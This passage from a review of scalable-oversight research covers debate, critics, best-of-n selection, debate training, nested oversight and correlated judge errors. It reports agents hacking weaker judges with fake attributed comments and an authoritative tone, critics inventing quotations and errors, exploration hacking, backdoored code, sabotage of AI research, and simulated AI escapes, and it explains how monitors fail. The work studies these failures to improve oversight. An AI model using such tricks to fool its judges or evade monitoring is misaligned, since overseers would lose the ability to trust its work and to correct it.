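| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
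| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Macro-F1 matters here because most proposed solutions were correct and consultancy makes judges more agreeable.

On the original five pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three and made no real difference on the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, debate's lead for the larger Qwen pair on code fell to 7 points because consultancy improved. On mathematics, debate significantly beat consultancy for two of the three pairings. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, so debate's advantage in that case came only from consultancy making the judge worse.

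One commenter objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject about equally often. If half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random, one who approves half of them scores 0.50, while one who approves 90% scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect could explain only about one point of the larger Qwen pair's gain on code. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pair and by about 11 for both puzzle pairings.

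The researchers found two conditions that held in the three original pairings where debate helped and failed in the two where it didn't. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism, not just summarise it. The three successful judges had worked through the problem themselves in 78–100% of their correct verdicts, depending on the pairing and format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 16–31% when there was a critic.

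This is relevant to the hope that checking work is easier than doing it. Every strong model in the original pairings was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but criticism from some of them didn't help, because an agent's skill at checking doesn't help a judge that can already check just as well.

It is less clear how much checking the successful judges did. Their macro-F1 scores were within three points of the critic's, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from judges "rubber stamping" a better classifier. The larger Qwen pair's judge caught 88% of the cases it should have when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop must come from harder questions, which both critic and judge are more likely to get wrong. Still, a judge that mostly follows the critic depends on the critic's honesty, and these critics had no reason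 to lie. They could agree with the solution if they thought it was right, which led the same commenter to call the setup a "scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both forms under training.

Five pairings are also too few to show which condition matters more, since in each pairing the two conditions either both held or both failed. The researchers advise developers to compare the critic with the judge on their own tasks before relying on debate. Another commenter pointed out that a critic from the judge's model family might miss the same errors as the judge, so mixed pairings could give different results.

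### Two advisers who may change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* replaces the contest between models with collaboration. Two strong models answer a question independently, and if their answers differ, they look for the specific point they disagree on. After each exchange, either may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and decides.

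The researchers tested this on 620 very hard questions that one model in a pair had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges. These are their average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both models argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
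| Always accept the better model's answer | 64.6% |

The judges in the debates did about as well as picking one of the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did much better, but a developer could have done slightly better than that by finding out which model was stronger and always believing it.

The judges contributed very little. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 such cases. For one pair of models, the researchers compared three judges of different ability. The weakest scored an average of 6.3 points higher with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger judges scored about three points higher with debate. The judges' small role in disagreement resolution explains this difference, since a judge that can't follow the dispute gains by letting the models settle it, whereas a more capable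 judge can learn from hearing both sides argue.

The method assumes that the models are honest. Two dishonest models could get the judge to accept a false answer just by agreeing on it. Honest models sometimes settled on a wrong answer too. On the hardest set of questions, judges were about 38% accurate when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 held a discussion, compared with about 57% when the models argued separately.

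### Choosing the solutions a judge likes best

An agent under training would gradually shift towards whatever the judge rewards. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates this pressure without training, by generating many solutions and favouring those the judge rates highest. If there are N solutions and one ranks r-th from the bottom, choosing the best of n random draws selects it with probability

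(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a random pick.

A critic can change which solution the judge rates highest. Suppose the judge gives a flashy solution 0.9 and a plain one 0.7. If the critic's best attack lowers the flashy solution's score to 0.2 and the plain one's only to 0.6, the plain solution wins. The researchers can strengthen the critic as they do the agent, by generating many critiques and favouring the most damaging.

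In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote everything and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged it. The 28 questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean. For the Lean questions, the judge had to predict whether the proof would pass. Each question took over 50,000 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500.

Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming questions raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. This judge hacking appeared with only ten to twenty draws. Adding a critic removed the effect on programming and reduced it on Lean. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Strengthening the critic made no measurable difference on average, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

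A follow-up analysis posted with the results suggests that extra critiques help, mainly because averaging the judge's score over many of them gives a steadier estimate. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions when the agent could reply.

One of the published examples shows that a critique can lower the judge's score without being correct. The solution was a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6, offered no counterexample and left the judge's score at 0.59. A strong critique gave the true value as 4, and the judge's score fell to 0. Arcadia Alignment describes this as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and an average of three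 more to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict from a false calculation, and a critic could invent a similar number to attack a correct solution.

Letting the agent reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but lowered it on Lean. This method chooses among solutions to one question at a time, so it can't reveal tricks that an agent might learn on one question and use on all the others.

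### Where the studies agree

Judges usually did worst when they heard only one unopposed advocate, a setup called consultancy. Kenton et al. and Pallavi Sudhir et al. both found that debate beat consultancy, as did Elasky et al. with their more capable judges. Debate's advantage over giving the judge no arguments was much less reliable. It appeared when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, or when the critic could recognise wrong solutions better than the judge could.

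Longer exchanges rarely helped. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debates of one round and three, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found none between two turns and four. In the original pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate 94–99% of the time. Arcadia Alignment's results on programming and puzzles are the exception. A single independent critique is therefore a sensible starting point for a developer who wants verdicts on finished work, provided the critic has first outperformed the judge on similar work with known answers.

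## What happens when the agent is trained against a weaker judge

Experiments with fixed models measure how often a judge is right about work that already exists. Training is a harder test of the judge, because the agent's work shifts towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

Suppose a judge accepts any wrong solution that contains a certain phrase, and an untrained agent uses the phrase once in 10,000 solutions. Someone who tests the judge on 1,000 solutions has about a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase. In training, however, the agent gets extra reward whenever it uses the phrase. If each round of training doubled how often the agent used it, the phrase would appear in more than 80% of solutions after 13 rounds. Arcadia Alignment's method of favouring the solutions a judge rates highest imitates only the start of this process, because it chooses among solutions that the untrained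 agent already writes.

### A mathematics agent and a smaller judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an agent on competition-style mathematics problems against a weaker judge. The agent was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve slightly more of the problems than the agent at the start, but the agent soon overtook it.

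The researchers compared training on the judge's verdicts alone (the baseline) with debate training and with training on correct answers. In debate training, one model learned to be both the solver and the critic, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's.

After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first turn. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the merits of the case. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks lead the solver to write correct solutions.

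### What the agent learned without a critic

In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising, while the agent's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The agent had learned to add comments to its solutions that it falsely attributed to the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

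A person who read a few of these solutions would have noticed the fake comments, but the developer would have more trouble spotting a trick that looked like ordinary mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the agent on only a fifth of the problems, and it learned to hack the judge faster. Its skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar on every problem, whereas different problems need different mathematics. So a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach the agent a trick that works on many others.

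In their post, they mainly worry about what else an agent learns from such rewards. For example, a coding agent might earn reward by altering the tests its program has to pass. If that succeeds often enough, the agent may learn more generally that it can ignore what users want whenever doing so gets results. They see preventing such lessons as the main purpose of debate training.

### What the critic changed

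With a critic, the agent's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued. The judge's verdicts also stayed closely related to the truth for much longer.

Debate's higher peak closed about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers, but that is only 2.1 percentage points. These figures come from four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

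The researchers consider the stability more important than the higher peak, and I think they are right. They could find each peak only because they had correct answers to problems outside the training set. On a task where nobody knows the answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and may train the agent well past the peak.

Some of the stability may come from slower learning. To keep debate training stable, the researchers made each adjustment to the model a quarter as large and used only half of each batch to train the solver. An agent that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Running the baseline at the same slower pace would show how much of the stability comes from the critic. However, there is some evidence that debate training had levelled off and wasn't just progressing more slowly. When the researchers matched solvers and critics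 from different stages of one run, the critic had stopped clearly improving after about 25% of training and the solver after about 40%.

Two simpler remedies made things worse. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, the agent learned to hack it faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. When the agent had to write its solutions in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the agent. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable average benefit from strengthening the critic, but it only selected among critiques an existing model could write.

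### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critics learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims, which often convinced the judge. They also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training they often admitted that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. Some critics were told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while others were told to present the strongest evidence against a solution. Both groups behaved the same way by the end of training, because both earned reward only when the judge turned against the solution.

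In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this.

A critic that always wins ruins training because the solver gets the same reward for right and wrong solutions. The table shows this with invented numbers and assumes that 80% of solutions are correct.

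| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average gain from being correct | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 84% |
| Overbearing | 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 42% |
| Unbeatable | 0% | 0% | 0 | 20% |

With the overbearing critic, the judge is wrong more often than right, yet the solver still gets more reward for being correct. That advantage disappears with the unbeatable critic. The judge's accuracy can therefore fall a long way before the solver stops learning, but a developer who sees only the judge's approval rate can't tell how close that point is.

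A word limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic can report an arithmetic slip in 50 words, but may need several pages to explain why an experiment doesn't support its conclusion. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players, and that finding a less restrictive method is essential. For long reports or research plans, the limit on honest criticism seems to me a more serious problem than the small gain in accuracy, because a word limit tight enough to stop bluffing may also exclude the most important criticism.

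### A judge that can't solve the problem itself

The standard judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems, so it could sometimes check a solution by working out the answer itself. The researchers also ran the training with the judge's step-by-step reasoning switched off, to make the judge depend more on the debaters.

In the baseline, the agent hacked the weaker judge faster than it had hacked the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more. With both, the agent was almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critic. Letting the solver reply had not helped with the standard judge. This is some of the best evidence so far that arguments can make up for a judge's weakness at reasoning when the judge has the same information as the debaters.

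The arguments themselves are less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed when the solver could not reply. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capitals. Its valid criticisms were nearly all about copying mistakes. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative sign in favour of longer debates, though they write that the debaters' behaviour was "not what we would have hoped for".

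Software could catch the made-up quotations, as it verified quotations in the experiments with hidden stories. Many of these bluffs would be easy to prevent if the critic then turned to honest criticism, but developers would have to keep adding rules if it found another kind of bluff.

Another experiment tested whether the critic failed because it couldn't tell which solutions were right or because it couldn't convince the judge. The researchers stopped training the solver and trained only the critic, using correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely. Either way, informed oversight requires more than a critic that can detect a flaw and has an incentive to report it.

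The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction both with and without a critic, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. In one run with the weakened judge, they told the critic to mislead as well. The solver still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a habit learned in training.

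### A similar experiment in which the judge got worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, in which an agent solved mathematics problems and a critic attacked its solutions before a weaker judge. As Kenton and colleagues describe the result, the agent's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed at first that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the agent could no longer answer.

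This resembles the overbearing critic in the table. The judge became less reliable overall, but it was still more likely to accept correct solutions than wrong ones, so the agent kept improving.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the difficulty of the problems. The agent in the other experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of its problems, and the judge assessed the solutions well. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the agent's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Some of the later gain in accuracy may therefore have come from learning to work within this limit. The Google DeepMind agent still had a lot of mathematics to learn, and its team also used more capable models and adjusted all of the agent's parameters.

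The word limits may matter more than any of these differences. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' study also exploited the judge until they were limited to 150 words or fewer. Repeating Wells and colleagues' experiment with critiques that short would help show which explanation is right. Carro and colleagues consider debate a promising way to train agents but count exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

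### Earlier training experiments

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama3-8B, to win debates about QuALITY stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was more capable than the debater, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. The researchers first trained the judge on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, because the original version sided with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time.

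The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate earlier debates. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such gain. The debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story after training as before it. The consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Debaters that did well with this judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge, but the link was much weaker for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned tricks that worked on this particular judge.

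Rebuttals contributed little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% after debates and 75% after speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. With a single consultant, it was 68%. Hearing both sides therefore seems to have mattered more than hearing them answer each other. The researchers also assigned each debater its answer, so the agents learned to argue without ever having to choose the right answer.

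In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker one could check. In each round, they gave the stronger model one of two roles at random. They rewarded it for convincing a small judge model with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. They also retrained the judge each round to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and it became harder to fool.

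People with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training progressed, but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Writing that was clear to a small model was therefore clearer to people too, and the solutions written to deceive the model also deceived people more often. The method used known correct answers throughout, so the results don't show that a developer without them could keep a judge reliable.

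Training against a weaker judge also made the agent worse at mathematics. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. That paper avoids the loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that the judge can check. The overseer also has to know that the rewritten solution matches the original. The paper proves that the two match if both the rewriting model and the judge play the training game perfectly.

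### Training on weak labels without arguments

A strong model can also learn from a weak one without arguments. Burns and colleagues had a weak model label questions and trained a strong model on those labels, a method they call weak-to-strong generalization. The strong model generally became more accurate than its supervisor, but less accurate than it would have been if trained on correct labels.

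Suppose 20% of the weak model's labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the strong model can't predict them from the questions, so it may learn the correct rule and answer nearly everything correctly. But if all the errors are on questions about large numbers, it can learn to answer those questions wrongly and everything else correctly, which would make it no more accurate than its supervisor.

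Fixed labels protect against judge hacking. The weak model produces them before training, on questions the agent doesn't choose, so the agent can't search for work that the weak model wrongly accepts. But the agent also has no chance to correct the weak model's mistakes. The method is hard to apply when the agent has to create something new, such as a research plan. Nobody can label a plan before it exists, and if someone judges it afterward, the agent can learn to exploit that person's errors.

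Lang, Huang and Li (2025) combined the two approaches. Kenton and colleagues explain that this study used material from strong debaters to train the weak supervisor. Kenton and colleagues never updated their own judge because they wanted one they could trust. A supervisor that learns from the agent's arguments may make better judgments, but it may also adopt the agent's mistakes.

### What a developer would need besides an accurate judge

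Even if the judge stayed accurate throughout training, the developer would still have to show that the finished agent was safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* works through this for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one rests on four claims:

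1. Training has taught both debaters to play almost as well as they can.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers to at most a small share of questions.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. So few errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if an agent engages in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a critic might recognise a certain kind of sabotage but never mention it. Its reward would then level off just as if it had nothing left to learn. Kenton and colleagues' critic levelled off early, and they used correct answers to find out whether it had unused ability. A developer without correct answers would need another test. One idea in the sketch is to keep training the critic while the solver stays the same. If the solver's reward doesn't fall,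 that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. According to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to get strong guarantees of this kind. Kenton and colleagues add that two already misaligned agents could cooperate to fool the judge.

The second claim depends on both the judge and the rules of the debate. A debater might change a word's meaning between subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Some true claims, especially about which research to pursue, may have no step-by-step argument. The sketch also requires a game in which both debaters do best by being honest. In Kenton and colleagues' game, critics did well by bluffing, so it doesn't meet this requirement, even though the solver gave more correct answers.

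In the sketch, the developer supports the third claim by continuing to train the agent while it is in use. Every action goes through a debate, and the developer updates the agent at regular intervals. This is meant to deal with an agent that behaves well only until its original training ends.

For the fourth claim, the developer in the sketch keeps the agent in an isolated data centre. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent sends out a research paper and the developer resets the data centre. Another copy of the model debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. The developer then has to calculate whether the agent could take enough bad actions in one run to do serious harm.

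Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, ten or more will occur in about one run in nine million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000, and badly throughout the other, has the same error rate. It could choose that run at random, so resetting the data centre wouldn't prevent this. The debates would have to miss all the bad actions in that run, which is most likely if those actions all exploit the same weakness in the judge. The developer therefore needs evidence that the errors don't cluster, as well as a low average error rate.

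*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment work tends to use one to justify a system after it is built. The debate sketch at least specifies how to train the agent and how to keep correcting it afterwards. But it covers only settings in which serious harm takes many bad actions. If a single action could be catastrophic, correcting the agent in the next round of training would be too late.

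## How large a capability gap oversight can bridge

A judge that works well with one agent may fail with a more capable successor. *Nested oversight* is meant to prevent this by having each model help oversee a slightly stronger one, so that no overseer has to judge an agent far more capable than itself.

Suppose a developer builds six models in turn, each somewhat better than the last. A person can check the first model's work without help. The first model then helps oversee the second, the second helps with the third, and so on. The capability gap between successive models can stay the same size, but the gap between the person and the newest model grows at every step. The gap between critic and judge depends instead on which models the developer puts in those roles, and it can be zero even when the agent is far more capable than both.

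People who propose nested oversight hope that the growing capability gap between the person and the newest model won't matter as long as every step in between is reliable.

### Four games between overseers and agents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how reliable those steps are. They used 14 language models of different ability in four games, each with an overseer and an agent that tries to defeat it:

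- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion and voting which other player is secretly killing them.
- In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the agents.
- In Backdoor Code, the agent alters a program so that it passes its tests but fails on one input of the agent's choosing, and the overseer looks for sabotage.
- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it.

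The researchers rated the players with Elo, the system used in chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((agent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the agent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%. In each game, a model has one rating as overseer and another as agent. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using the models' ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

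"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that as a model's general ability grows, its skill at a game stays flat until it is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off when better play is impossible. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game. Among the oversight games, extra general ability helped the overseer more than the agent in Mafia and Wargames. In Debate, more capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while debaters' ratings stayed flat, presumably because a debater who was better at lying also faced a better opponent. In Backdoor Code, overseers started with an advantage, but agents gained more from extra ability.

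Engels and colleagues used these trends to calculate how often a whole chain of overseers would succeed against an agent 400 Arena points above the first overseer. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the best result.

| Game | Estimated success of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Success falls further as the gap widens. A post about the paper *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* puts success near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but the paper's own curve for Debate levels off around 50%.

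The models in the experiment spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the straight lines continue. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where the drop to 10% comes from extending the lines. Within the tested range, even the strongest agents didn't clearly win more than half their games against the weakest overseers.

### How far the games resemble judging real work

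Backdoor Code is the closest to judging a finished product, but its score depends on whether the agent can write a working backdoor as well as on whether the overseer can detect it. If the agent fails in five attempts, the overseer wins. Stronger agents did better because more of their backdoors worked, but those backdoors were no better at escaping detection. The result is therefore poor evidence that overseers get worse at spotting sabotage as agents improve. The rules also count only sabotaged programs, so an overseer that called every program suspicious would never lose, even though a developer using it would have to throw away all the good work too.

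Mafia and Wargames don't produce any work for an overseer to judge. In Wargames, Gemini 2.0 Flash narrates events and determines whether the AI system escaped, so winning depends partly on that model's plausibility judgments. In all four games, the researchers prompted the agents to misbehave but didn't train them to do it well. Debate was the only game in which the overseer had a critic arguing against the agent.

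A single game is also a poor guide to what happens over many attempts. If a monitor stops one escape in ten and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, the monitor has an 88% chance of stopping at least one. That is enough only if the developer shuts the agent down after catching it once and any earlier escapes do no lasting harm.

The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often real oversight would fail. The differences between the games are more useful, because they suggest that the size of the gap oversight can bridge depends on the task. Oversight may work across a 400-point gap on a task where extra ability mostly helps the overseer, but have almost no chance across the same gap when extra ability mostly helps the agent.

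### When small steps beat one large one

Splitting a capability gap into smaller steps makes each step easier to oversee, but creates more steps that can fail. Which effect is larger depends on whether the overseer or the agent wins when they have the same general ability.

The table applies the formula used by Engels and colleagues to an 800-point gap. It assumes that each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game. In one version, an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an agent of equal general ability, and in the other it has no advantage.

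| Steps | Each step, with advantage | Whole chain, with advantage | Each step, no advantage | Whole chain, no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 36% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, four steps do much better than one, but eight do worse than four. Without it, every extra step lowers the chance of success. Even infinitely small steps wouldn't help, because an overseer evenly matched with the agent still loses half the time.

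Small steps therefore help only on tasks that already favour the overseer. Nested oversight can extend that advantage but can't create it, so it matters more whether checking work is easier than doing it. The developer may be able to create the advantage by other means, such as giving the overseer tests, records of the agent's work or more time.

### Five steps at 90 per cent

If each step in a chain succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, five steps all succeed with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. With seven steps, the probability falls below half. For a five-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. The overseer would then need an Elo rating about 670 points above the agent's in that game.

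The 59% depends on two assumptions: that failures are independent, and that nobody corrects them later. The table shows what happens when these change.

| Failures in the chain | Chance that all five steps end well |
|---|---|
| Independent, never corrected | 59% |
| Independent, with a later check that catches one in five | 66% |
| Independent, with a later check that catches four in five | 90% |
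| The same cases defeat every overseer, never corrected | 90% |

The two 90% results have different consequences. If the later check is good, the developer can keep improving the chain by adding more checks. But if all five overseers fail on the same cases, a sixth with the same weakness would also miss them, and training could teach the agent to exploit that weakness.

Whether an error can be corrected also depends on what went wrong. If a copy in iterated amplification gives a wrong sum, the person could catch it by asking for the numbers to be added again in a different order. The voting that Meyerson and colleagues used on puzzle moves corrects errors in a similar way, as long as the errors are independent enough. Nested oversight can fail worse if a developer comes to trust a model that is trying to mislead its overseers, because that model then helps oversee its successor and may deliberately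 approve the successor's faults. The next step no longer has a 90% chance of success, and any later check that relies on the same model is compromised too.

Engels and colleagues also consider failures that nobody can recover from. They define a "control half-life" as the time until the chance of having avoided every such failure falls to 50%. If each new system a developer oversees carries a 10% risk of such a failure, the half-life is between six and seven systems.

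### Models make similar mistakes

If models from different developers made very different mistakes, a chain could correct many of its own errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are.

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

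similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If two equally accurate models instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Whenever one of these models is wrong, the other is wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if they were independent. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

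The researchers first had nine models judge 39 others' answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a much larger Llama model 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Developers can't solve this by only stopping models from judging themselves, because the bias extends to other models that make similar mistakes.

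The researchers then compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers, so shared ownership can't explain the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same underlying design.

These results come mostly from multiple-choice questions, and nobody has shown that similarity itself causes the judges' bias. Goel and colleagues point out that this is hard to test because it would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable. Similar mistakes on exam questions also don't prove that models would miss the same flaw in a research plan. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests the problem isn't limited to exams. It compared language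 models with a different kind of model judge and found that the two made correlated errors when grading work against written criteria. Using each supplier's more expensive version didn't remove the correlation.

A developer who ignores the errors that judges share will trust their agreement too much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined tests of whether one system was better than another. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every judge's vote as independent evidence found a significant difference, while a test that allowed for shared errors did not. Choosing more accurate judges did not necessarily make their errors more independent.

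In a chain, an error near the bottom may therefore survive every later check. The person at the start would see a long series of approvals that might be little more informative than the first alone.

### Do errors build up when each model trains the next?

Engels and colleagues only calculated how a chain would perform. Two studies from 2026 built chains and trained each model on guidance from the previous one. Neither study used arguments or critics, so they test whether skill is preserved as it passes from one model to the next, which iterated amplification also requires.

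In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a chain of models on chess puzzles. The weakest, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. It labelled puzzles with the moves it chose. A larger model trained on those labels and then labelled puzzles for the next model, and so on up to a model with 14 billion parameters. That model solved 39.1% of puzzles, compared with 38.1% when it trained directly on the smallest model's labels.

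The chain did much better when the researchers removed doubtful labels. They trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity whether its chosen move was right. About 95% of the smallest model's labels that passed this filter were correct, although the model usually chose the wrong move. The filter also tended to keep easier puzzles. With filtered labels, the largest model solved 44.1% of puzzles after one step and 48.2% after the whole chain.

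Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, got the opposite result in mathematics. They used correct answers to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which then guided larger models by rating each word of their solutions. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 77.7% accuracy when the smallest model guided it directly and 76.8% when the guidance passed through a chain of intermediate models. The differences are small and come from single runs, but all eight chains did worse than direct guidance, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones.

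A higher-scoring model wasn't always a better teacher. A third model learned slightly less from the second model in the chain, which scored 53.0%, than from the first, which scored 39.8%. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only part of what the first model learned.

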